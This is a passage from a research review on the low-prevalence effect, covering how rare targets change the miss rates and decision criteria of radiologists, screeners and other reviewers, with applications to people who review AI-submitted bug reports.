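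They doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on the answer. That seems right about effort, but believing the patient is real could also make a radiologist more reluctant to report an abnormality, because a false positive sends a healthy woman for further tests. In the laboratory, a false positive had no consequences. This difference would shift the criterion in the same direction as the difference in prevalence, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

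Other evidence makes prevalence the more likely cause of at least part of the gap. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked people to search mammograms for a particular cancer at high and low prevalence, and also found the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues cite earlier evidence that prevalence affects specialists who screen for cervical cancer. Neither study is as realistic as the one with planted mammograms, but Kunar, Watson and colleagues ran both conditions in the laboratory, so their comparison does not depend on whether people think a patient is waiting.

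### Radiologists who did not miss more

Ten years earlier, in 2003, David Gur and his co-workers had instead reported no prevalence effect. In their study, 14 readers looked for three kinds of abnormality in chest images at five levels of prevalence and rated how confident they were that each abnormality was present. From these ratings, the researchers calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen image with the abnormality than to a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC did not change significantly with prevalence.

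The AUC measures how well a reader distinguishes abnormal images from normal ones. It doesn't depend on her criterion for recalling a patient, so misses can rise a lot while the AUC stays constant. Suppose a reader recalls every patient whose image she rates above 50, and then starts rating every image ten points lower. Her AUC is the same because the images are still ranked in the same order, but she will recall fewer patients and miss more disease.

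Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, went back to the same data to see whether the ratings themselves had moved. They had, but upwards. The average ratings at the highest and lowest prevalence were:

| Abnormality | Prevalence | Average rating, abnormality absent | Average rating, abnormality present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28%, then 3% | 17.4, then 21.1 | 34.8, then 38.8 |
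| Lung nodule | 21%, then 2% | 15.4, then 20.1 | 52.6, then 57.6 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 21%, then 2% | 4.7, then 6.0 | 59.8, then 61.7 |

As prevalence fell, ratings rose by similar amounts for images with and without the abnormality, which is why the AUC had stayed level. The trend was statistically significant and common among individual readers. For nodules, Gur and colleagues report that ratings of images without a nodule rose for 13 of the 14 readers. Evans and colleagues cite this reanalysis as consistent with a criterion shift. It does show a shift, but in the opposite direction from the baggage experiments, because these readers became more confident that disease was present when it was rarer.

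Two features of the study limit how far it counts against those experiments. The readers gave ratings without deciding whether to act, so we don't know at what rating they would have recalled a patient. The highest prevalence was also only 28%, so the study compared uncommon abnormalities with rare ones, whereas the visual search experiments used a baseline of 50%.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, a separate group, Reed, Ryan and colleagues, gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images, of which 15 were abnormal. Some readers were told beforehand that 9 images were abnormal, some 15 and some 22, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalyses this study and a similar one by the same group. The researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected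 the experts' interpretation, Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports.

The stated numbers did change how long the radiologists spent on normal images. Across the two studies, they took 8 to 10 seconds per image when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. Surprisingly, halving the time made no difference to their accuracy, perhaps because these images needed only a few seconds. The lowest number they were told was 9 abnormal images in 30, or 30%, and the true share was always half, so the result is weak evidence of how a reader would perform after hundreds of clear images in a row.

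### Rare cancers among common lesions

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues kept the overall prevalence of lesions at 50% but made some kinds rarer than others. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung scans, for up to one second per scan. A bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless, appeared in 40% of the scans. A ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer, appeared in 8%, and an obvious cancer appeared in 2%. Participants pressed one key for each kind of lesion and another if they saw none. The researchers counted a miss only when someone answered "none" for a scan with a lesion.

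| | Bulla (40% of scans) | Ground-glass nodule (8%) | Cancer (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' miss rate | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Novices' miss rate | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless lesion more often than either of the rare, serious ones. The novices' miss rate rose as lesions became rarer, but it varied so much from person to person that the differences were not significant. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing which lesions are serious kept the radiologists from missing the rare ones more often.

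In an earlier baggage experiment with a similar design, by contrast, observers missed rare kinds of target more often. Half of the trials contained a target, and the four kinds appeared in 34%, 10%, 5% and 1% of trials. Nakashima and colleagues note, however, that nobody ran a statistical test on the difference in misses. The phone game also suggests that people overlook rare kinds of item.

The lung task was much easier than most. The researchers chose targets that novices could recognise: a bulla showed as a black circle, a nodule as a grey one and a cancer as a white one. The radiologists' d′ was above 4.4 in every session, compared with about 1.4 for the planted mammograms. When targets are this distinct, even a large change of criterion produces few misses, because hardly any target looks doubtful. Half the scans also contained a lesion, so "none" was never a safe default answer. The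 study is good evidence that experts can watch for a rare and serious target while finding common ones, but it doesn't test what happens when nearly every image is clear.

### Experts and non-experts reading hip X-rays

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, found different shifts in medical experts and non-experts. They sent doctors and medical students two online sets of 50 hip X-rays, one with 40 fractures and 10 healthy hips, the other with 10 fractures and 40 healthy hips. Radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians counted as experts because they see hip fractures in their daily work. The non-experts included paediatricians, neurologists and students. Participants could complete either set or both, and nobody told them how many fractures to expect.

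When fractures fell from 80% of the images to 20%, the experts' miss rate rose from 19.7% to 23.6% and their criterion became slightly more conservative, from −0.07 to 0.05. The non-experts' miss rate fell from 27.9% to 24.6%, and their criterion moved the other way, from 0.00 to −0.11. Both groups' ability to tell a fracture from a healthy hip barely changed, and the experts were better at it in both sets.

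The difference between the two groups' shifts was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither group's own shift was. There is therefore only weak evidence that non-experts became more willing to report rare fractures or that experts became less willing.

The design adds to the uncertainty. The two sets shared only 15 images, so a few hard X-rays in one of them could look like an effect of prevalence. The 20% set had only ten fractures, so each one missed added ten percentage points to a participant's miss rate. Zhang and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 60%. The experts' criterion shift of 0.12 is small compared with the shift of 0.44 between clinic and laboratory in the mammogram study, but a 20% fracture rate is not very rare.

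### What 62 comparisons show together

In 2026, Caruso and colleagues pooled experiments that had tested people at both a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). For each of the 62 comparisons, they calculated how much the criterion and discrimination changed between the two prevalences. They converted each change to Hedges' g so that they could compare experiments with different displays and scales. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which here measure how much observers differ from one another.

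People demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The average g for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is negative because the low-prevalence value was subtracted from the medium-prevalence one. Researchers often call a g of 0.8 large. If observers' criteria follow a bell curve, a g of this size means that the average observer at low prevalence was stricter than about 96% of observers at medium prevalence.

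The shift of 1.80 is measured in standard deviations of the criterion, so it does not mean that people missed 1.8 times as many targets. In the hip study, that standard deviation was about 0.36, which makes the shift roughly 0.65 on the criterion scale. If the criterion of the example reviewer, whose two error rates were both 10%, rises by 0.65 and her discrimination stays the same, she will miss 26% of genuine items and accept fewer than 3% of false ones. Her increase in misses is of the same order as the increases in the laboratory experiments, although the standard deviation will differ from task to task.

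The average g for discrimination was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The interval includes both zero and a difference of a third of a standard deviation in favour of medium prevalence, so the data do not prove that discrimination stays the same.

Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that prevalence left the AUC unchanged, while visual search researchers found that low prevalence raised the miss rate. Both can be right if rarity makes people less willing to flag an item but no worse at telling targets from non-targets, which would resolve much of the dispute. People given the same images under other conditions can therefore find many of the missed targets, as the six radiologists did with the planted mammograms, though they will usually flag more healthy images too.

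The criterion also shifts more when prevalence falls further, by about 0.054 standard deviations for each additional percentage point. On that estimate, a fall from 50% to 2% would produce a shift about 1.2 standard deviations larger than a fall from 50% to 25%. This may be one reason why studies with a narrower range found little effect. The estimate is most reliable between 2% and 5%, where most of the low-prevalence conditions lie. Few experiments in the analysis had a low-prevalence condition below 1% or above 10%, where curl's 11% and 15% would fall.

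Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the shift between professionals and novices, or between medical images and other kinds. But results varied considerably between studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from −3.50 to −0.10 for the criterion. A new experiment should therefore show a shift towards strictness, but the shift could be anywhere from very large to barely detectable. For discrimination, the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so a particular task could well show a change in either direction.

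The average of −1.80 probably overstates the effect. Small studies tended to report bigger criterion shifts than large ones, and Egger's test, a statistical check for this pattern, was significant (p = 0.013). This can happen when small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished, or when small studies use different tasks that really do produce larger effects. Caruso and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They argue that unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding, partly because the whole prediction interval is negative. This is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less so about its size, because the interval comes from the same studies and would share their bias. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the published papers did not give enough data and the missing figures were not available.

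The phone-game records show the same rise in misses, and with millions of trials they avoid the problems of a small study. The meta-analysis includes Nakashima and colleagues' lung study but not the phone-game records. It also excludes the planted mammograms, the airport screeners, Gur's experiment and the hip X-rays, so its pooled average does not settle the disagreement between them.

The distinction between discrimination and criterion cannot explain the ratings that Gur and colleagues published in 2007. Their 14 readers became more confident that disease was present when it was rarer, but they should have become less confident if rarity always made people stricter. The non-experts in the hip study may have shifted the same way. In both studies, people judged medical images without being told after each one whether they were right, whereas Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts towards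 strictness in experiments that gave such feedback.

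## Why do reviewers' standards move, and in which direction?

People usually become stricter when they know, from being told or from feedback after each answer, that what they are looking for is rare. People who don't know this sometimes become more lenient and accept borderline cases. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand more evidence as genuine claims become rarer, even though she will then miss a larger share of them.

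### A criterion and a quitting threshold

Someone searching an X-ray of a suitcase for a knife decides whether each object she looks at is a knife and, if it isn't, whether to look at another object or clear the bag. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that both decisions change when knives are rare. Her criterion rises, so she needs more evidence before she calls an object a knife. Her quitting threshold, the time she spends searching before she clears the bag, falls. She may therefore miss a knife because she looked at it and dismissed it, or because she stopped before reaching it.

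A stricter criterion makes a screener miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Quitting the search early saves time, but if she already raises few false alarms, the main effect on her accuracy is more misses. This can lower her measured d′ even though she is as good as ever at recognising a knife.

When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags, people raised more false alarms, but their frequent "yes" answers were no faster than usual. Their rare "no" answers became much slower, as one would expect if people who are confident that a target is there keep looking for it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people speed up whichever answer they give most often, and that fast "no" answers cause the misses when targets are rare.

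In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "no" changed with it, but their d′ and the time they took to answer "yes" did not. The criterion lagged slightly behind prevalence, so at the same prevalence people made different numbers of errors depending on whether targets were becoming rarer or more common. If reviewers of AI claims behave similarly, they may keep applying a strict standard for a while after genuine findings become more common in their queue.

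Quitting early cannot explain every case. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people monitoring a continuously changing display, which has no separate images to give up on. They attribute the low prevalence effect in such displays to the activation threshold, which is how promising an object must look before the observer examines it closely. An observer with a high threshold can pass over a target even with plenty of time left.

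### Misses that people notice too late

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that in many misses of rare targets, the observer sees the target but presses "no" out of habit, then realises the mistake a moment later. They asked twenty young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 pictured objects. Ten had an extra key that let them reverse their previous answer.

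| Displays containing a tool | Misses without the extra key | Misses with the extra key, before corrections | Misses with the extra key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed almost two-thirds of the misses when tools were rarest, and 94% of all corrections were to misses. People without the extra key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. After missing a rare tool, they took 161 milliseconds longer over the next display than they had taken just before it, even though nobody had told them they were wrong.

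Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses once people can correct themselves. After corrections, people still missed 10% of the rarest tools and 4% of the most common ones, and a study with ten people in each group could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

Fleck and Mitroff's explanation also does not easily account for an experiment in which Wolfe and his co-workers gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff reply that they may have waited before starting to search, or may not have slowed down enough to overcome the habit of answering "no". The habit alone would not explain why people in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment did not speed up when "yes" was the usual answer.

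A hasty key press is unlikely to be why a reviewer misses a genuine bug report, whatever its importance in fast laboratory tasks. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that it mattered much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and sees fewer than 100 in a day. Each of curl's reviewers spent at least half an hour on a report. A reviewer's verdict depends much more on how much evidence she requires and how long she tries to reproduce the flaw before closing the report.

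### How strict should a reviewer be?

Signal detection theory gives an exact answer to this question for a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible. Suppose that she sums up the evidence for each claim in a single number x. In the equal-width model, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for false claims and on +d′/2 for genuine ones. She accepts a claim when x is above her criterion c, so her error rates are

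miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)  and  false acceptance rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Dividing the height of the genuine curve at x by the height of the false curve gives the likelihood ratio, which simplifies to e^(d′x). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim with evidence x is genuine are then

b/(1 − b) × e^(d′x)

where b is the base rate. If both kinds of error count equally, she should accept the claim whenever these odds are better than even. Setting the odds to 1 and solving for x gives the best criterion:

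c* = ln[(1 − b)/b] / d′

At a base rate of 50%, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is neutral. As b falls, c* rises. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, it produces these results:

| Base rate | Best criterion | Miss rate | False acceptance rate | Errors per 1,000 claims | Errors if she rejects every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
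| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |

The reviewer in the last row misses nine out of ten genuine findings, but no other criterion would give her fewer errors overall. So a rise in misses doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has become careless or worse at her job.

The last row also shows why the number of errors is a poor measure of success when genuine claims are rare. After reading 1,000 claims, this reviewer does hardly better than someone who rejects them all unread. With a neutral criterion, she would find about eight of the ten genuine claims instead of one, but she would also accept 157 false ones.

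The best criterion moves further when claims are harder to judge, because d′ is in the denominator. At a base rate of 10%, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 would make the fewest errors by missing 96% of genuine claims, compared with 54% for a reviewer with a d′ of 2. Laboratory tasks may be easier than real ones. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, note that most research on rare targets has used fully visible ones, whereas real targets are often partly hidden.

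So far, a miss has counted the same as a false acceptance. If a miss is K times as costly, the best criterion becomes

c* = (ln[(1 − b)/b] − ln K) / d′

This is zero when K equals (1 − b)/b. At a base rate of 1%, a miss must therefore cost 99 times as much as a false acceptance before the neutral criterion is best again. At 10%, the ratio is 9. At curl's 5% in 2025 it would be 19, and at the 15% of April 2026 just under 6. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, the best reviewer's error rates depend on K as follows:

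| Cost of a miss, relative to a false acceptance | Miss rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 99 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 56% |

Time spent reading a report doesn't count towards the harm of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it, because the reviewer spends that time either way. A false acceptance leads to wasted work, such as a needless patch and a public advisory. Missing a flaw that lets a malicious server run code on users' machines could plausibly do well over 99 times as much harm, but missing a minor flaw that nobody has ever run into probably would not. The same reviewer should therefore require less evidence for a claim that would be serious if true than for a minor one.

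When the planted mammograms were read in the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers, the radiologists had a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16. By this formula, they would have made the fewest errors with a much stricter criterion of about 3.4, but they would have missed nearly every cancer. A criterion of 0.16 is best for someone who considers a miss about 80 times as bad as a false positive. In the laboratory, the corresponding figure was less than 2. Perhaps the radiologists gave misses more weight when the patients were real, or perhaps people adjust to a low base rate much less than the formula requires. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

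### When rarity widens a category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6% for some students. By the last 200 dots, these students were calling some dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change their judgements.

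Prevalence-induced concept change is this widening of a category when its examples become rare. It reduces misses and increases false acceptances, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Levari and colleagues found that it persisted when they warned students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or even paid them for consistency. It also occurred when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. When they made blue dots more common, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

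Two further studies used more complex categories. In one, people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to classify faces as threatening that they had previously considered harmless. In the other, people acted as an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. For some of them, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, and by the end these people were rejecting more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than at the start. They were looking for unethical proposals, so rejecting one was equivalent to answering "yes, this dot is blue". A reviewer of AI claims who drifted in the same direction would accept more doubtful claims.

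Levari and colleagues attribute the effect to people judging things against what they have recently seen. After a long run of purple dots, a bluish-purple one looks blue. Similarly, a mediocre bug report might look convincing after fifty hopeless ones.

Blue has no exact natural boundary, so the students in Levari and colleagues' study were inconsistent but not necessarily wrong. Many questions about AI claims do have a definite answer, such as whether an input crashes a program. Others, such as whether a bug is serious enough to be a vulnerability, are more like deciding what counts as blue. Curl raised its standard for its lowest severity class when confirmed vulnerabilities were becoming more common, which resembles how the students' definition of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. But curl's team was also overworked, which is reason enough to raise a standard deliberately.

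### How feedback changes the direction

Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right, but the people in Wolfe's 2005 tool search did. A team that included both Levari and Wolfe then tested whether this difference explained the opposite results. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), they showed people the same kind of dots under two conditions, with feedback after every answer and with no feedback. Each condition began with 200 dots, half of them blue. The share of blue dots then dropped to 10% for the remaining 400, without warning.

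The 51 people in the analysis did both conditions, some starting with feedback and some without. After the drop, they called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, whatever the shade, and more dots blue when they didn't. Their ability to tell the two halves of the colour range apart hardly changed in either condition, so the shift was in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady but monitor different things. The earlier example of a reviewer with error rates of 10% shows how this could work when the base rate falls from 50% to 10%.

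With feedback, the reviewer can see that she at first wrongly accepts as many claims as she wrongly rejects. After the base rate falls, she wrongly accepts nine for each one she wrongly rejects, so she concludes that she is too lenient and becomes stricter. Without feedback, she sees only that she used to accept half of the claims and now accepts fewer than a fifth. If she doesn't realise that fewer of the claims are now genuine, she may conclude that she has become too strict and start accepting more.

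When genuine claims are rare, a reviewer who aims to accept as many false claims as she misses genuine ones will be less strict than one who minimises total errors. With a d′ of 2, the first reviewer would miss about 39% of genuine claims at a base rate of 10%, and 68% at 1%. The second would miss about 54% and 90%. If people do aim for balance, they would become stricter when genuine claims are rare, but stop well short of the criterion that maximises accuracy.

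This explanation is harder to reconcile with the warnings in Levari's experiment. Students who were told that blue dots would definitely become rarer should have expected to answer "blue" less often, yet they widened the category as much as the others did. Lyu and colleagues respond that even well-informed people often fail to take base rates properly into account. Levari's own explanation handles this result more easily, because a bluish purple dot can still look blue among purple ones, even to someone who knows why there are so many purple dots. Both processes may be at work.

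In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and rounded ones became rare. With feedback, people again became stricter. Without feedback, they became looser only if they had not yet done the feedback condition. Those who had just finished 400 trials with feedback and few rounded shapes stayed strict. The effect of experiencing a low base rate can therefore continue after feedback stops.

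These experiments also provide evidence about hasty key presses. After targets became rare, people who had feedback, or had recently had it, sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the roundest shapes. People who had never had feedback did not, although "no" was the right answer just as often for them. If these misses were slips caused by the habit of pressing "no", both groups should have made them. Lyu and colleagues suspect that some people with feedback decided too quickly, since responses became faster at low prevalence. Deciding too quickly would be closer to a lower quitting threshold than to a slip of the finger.

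### Blood cells and skin lesions

A dot has one relevant property, whereas a medical image has many. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Half of the cells were blasts at first and 20% later, and nobody told the participants about the change. Everyone did the task both with and without feedback. The regression estimates in the paper imply these average criteria, where a higher number is stricter:

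| | 50% blast cells | 20% blast cells | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 | +0.59 |
| Novices without feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Professionals with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.26 |
| Professionals without feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

With feedback, both groups became stricter as blast cells became rarer. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly, so the widening that Levari and colleagues found did not appear.

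The table also shows that feedback made people respond to the drop in prevalence but did not make them stricter overall. The professionals were stricter without feedback than with it at both base rates. Some of the strictness without feedback carried over from an earlier block with feedback. Novices who did the feedback condition first already had a criterion of 0.89 when they started the no-feedback condition. But professionals who began without feedback had a criterion of 0.37 before anything in the experiment could have made them strict. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that they brought this standard from work, where they may be used to seeing few blast cells.

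The professionals' criterion moved less than half as far as the novices', possibly because they needed to shift less. They were much better at telling the cells apart, with a d′ of about 1.6 at the lower base rate, compared with 0.6 for the novices. By the formula for the best criterion, a reviewer minimising errors would have raised her criterion by about 0.9 with the professionals' d′, but by about 2.3 with the novices'. Both groups moved between a quarter and a third of the way to the best criterion, so the professionals' smaller shift may not be a sign that expertise protects against the low-prevalence effect.

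Similar shifts can arise in different ways. In an earlier study of the same task, Trueblood and her co-workers told people how common blast cells would be. They then used response times to model each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards "yes" or "no". For novices, a low base rate mostly moved the starting point closer to "no", so they leaned that way before looking at the cell. For experts, it had more effect on how they interpreted the evidence from the cell. An expert affected in this way might not notice the bias, because the cell would look more normal to her.

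The skin-lesion study, Wolfe's (2022) *How one block of trials influences the next*, was much larger, with more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of a medical image-labelling app. Users decided whether each lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole, in contests of 80 images of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas. With feedback, they were clearly stricter in the contests with fewer melanomas. Without feedback, their average criterion was 0.34 when half the lesions were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.47).

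Many people took part in several contests, so Wolfe could check whether one affected the next. When a contest gave feedback, people became stricter in the next one if it had few melanomas and more lenient if it had many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next contest as in the first, and it did not depend significantly on the time between contests. Contests without feedback had little or no effect on the next. Medical students were better at the task than other groups, but medical expertise made no difference to this carry-over.

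Concept change thus seems to weaken as the task becomes less like judging a colour. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that concept change needs a category with an unclear boundary, and that the boundary for cell images is clearer than for "blue" but vaguer than for "gun". Experiments on whether two photographs show the same person fit this pattern only roughly. Without feedback, people's standards became looser in one experiment, became slightly looser in another, and did not change in a third. Fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and did not change without it, according to Lyu and colleagues' 2021 paper.

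### Feedback in visual search

In visual search, a lack of feedback usually weakens the shift towards strictness without reversing it. When Caruso and colleagues compared experiments that gave feedback after every trial with those that gave none, the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback (b = −0.969, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). The average shift across all their comparisons was −1.80, so the average without feedback must be between about −0.8 and −1.8, which is still a large move towards strictness.

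The size of this difference is very uncertain, since the interval runs from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues also ran 24 regressions and found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. But they had set out to test feedback and had predicted the direction of its effect. Because the comparison is between studies that may also have differed in other ways, the experiments that switched feedback on and off for the same people are better evidence that feedback is the cause.

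Feedback may need to be immediate to have this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments that summarised people's performance after each block and those that gave no feedback, though all six estimates for block feedback came from a single publication. The researchers suggest that people pick up a low base rate more through repeated experience than by deliberate reasoning, since delayed feedback is known to disrupt only the first kind of learning.

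A newer study by one of the same researchers complicates the finding that search is never reversed. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare and spent less time on displays without one. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in either measure, but they raised more false alarms when Ts were rare. Cox interprets this as concept change, although misses did not fall as they usually do. The high starting point of 80% may also matter, because most other experiments begin at 50%.

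Feedback cannot be the only cause of strictness. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, yet people without the correction key missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. These people had, however, seen the prevalence on the screen before each set of trials. Trueblood's participants also became stricter without feedback after learning how common blast cells would be, and the radiologists who read the planted mammograms knew from experience that cancers are rare. Like the people who got feedback, they all knew roughly how rare the targets were. Levari's students, by contrast, knew only that blue dots would become rarer, and such a general warning may not be enough to make people stricter.

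Reviewers outside the laboratory often get feedback on only some of their decisions. Wolfe gives the example of airport screeners, who may learn that an alarm was false when someone opens the bag, but probably hear nothing about a weapon they let through. A maintainer who accepts a false bug report may likewise discover the mistake while writing the patch, but may never hear again about a genuine report she wrongly closes. On Lyu and colleagues' account, feedback that reveals mainly false acceptances should make a reviewer stricter, perhaps more so than complete feedback would. Their experiments did not test this, because people learned the result of either every answer or none.

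## Do findings from images hold for written claims and alarms?

A reviewer reading a bug report, whether from a person or a machine, starts with the location of the alleged flaw and an argument that it is real. A screener looking at an X-ray of a suitcase has to work out whether there is a knife and where it is. Reviewing claims is therefore more like deciding whether a single blood cell is a blast than like searching a picture for a tool. Studies of emails, ID photographs, spoken statements and alarms give less consistent results than the visual search experiments do, and none of them tested experts on AI claims.

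### Searching an image and judging a claim

Some explanations for misses depend on search. A screener can clear a bag before her eyes reach the knife, or pass over the knife without examining it closely. Neither is likely when a report directs the reviewer to a particular function. But a reviewer can still miss a genuine finding by applying a stricter criterion, which doesn't depend on search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the usual pattern among annotators, people who label items for AI systems. They missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of the studies, the average annotator missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

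A reviewer who has read the report could still quit early while checking it. To check a claimed vulnerability, she has to search the program for a way an attacker's input could reach the faulty code, then try to trigger the flaw. If her first attempt fails, the claim may be false or she may need another hour. She will probably stop sooner if she expects most reports to be false. The visual search experiments make this plausible, but they only measured the seconds people spent on a picture.

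The shift towards strictness can also disappear or reverse when people classify items one at a time without feedback, as it did with Levari's written research proposals. A reviewer who never learns whether her verdicts were right might therefore become more lenient as genuine claims become rarer.

### Rare phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or other private information. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Phishing attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, as detection did in the airport phone game. However, each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so one miss changed that person's miss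 rate by 33 percentage points.

Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate this result with real emails and more of them. Wei randomly assigned people to phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% and found no significant difference in miss rates, criterion or discrimination. One possible reason is that Sawyer and Hancock's participants also had clerical work to do, whereas Wei's only had to pick out the phishing emails. Reviewing bug reports is closer to Wei's task. But people have few chances to miss an attack when attacks are this rare, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Neither study included the 50% baseline that most visual search experiments use.

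Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which software that blocks most attacks leaves people more likely to miss the rest. A phishing filter removes the items that the person is supposed to notice. Filtering AI claims should instead make reviewers less likely to miss genuine ones if the filter works, because it removes false claims and makes genuine ones more common in the queue.

### Faces that do not match

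Checking a photo ID is closer to reviewing a claim, because the screener knows which two things to compare. Papesh and Goldinger showed people a face beside an ID card and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that people missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when one pair in ten was.

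Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) examined the roles of feedback and criterion shifts in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*. Caruso and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy. People in these experiments had as much time as they wanted, but they still missed rare mismatches when the researchers warned them after errors, told them to deliberate carefully or let them reconsider their first answer. Fleck and Mitroff's tool searchers had corrected most of their misses when they had the chance. The difference suggests that people comparing faces had looked at both and judged them similar enough to match, rather than just pressing the wrong key.

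Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, measured the criterion and discrimination separately. In their first experiment, 91 students each judged 140 pairs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. Discrimination (d′) did not differ significantly between the three groups, but students needed more evidence to call a pair a mismatch when mismatches were rarer. A finer analysis using confidence ratings did find small differences in discrimination. The two photographs of each person were taken on the same day in the first experiment, but at least six months or a year apart in later experiments, which made the comparison harder. The low-prevalence effect was larger in those later experiments, where low prevalence worsened discrimination as well as shifting the criterion. Feedback also made the effect larger.

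These results suggest that the effect can occur without search and may be larger for difficult claims. However, in four earlier experiments, people detected mismatched pairs of faces equally well whether mismatches made up 2% or 50% of the pairs, even under time pressure. Feedback may explain part of the disagreement.

The findings above don't cover cases where a machine has already given its opinion, as an AI system does when it submits a claim. Mueller and colleagues had Londoners judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches. Participants judged each pair first unaided, then again after seeing a face-recognition system's output. The system was right about every pair, and the researchers had told participants that its accuracy on earlier pairs was over 99.9%. Participants could have scored 100% by always agreeing with it, but none did.

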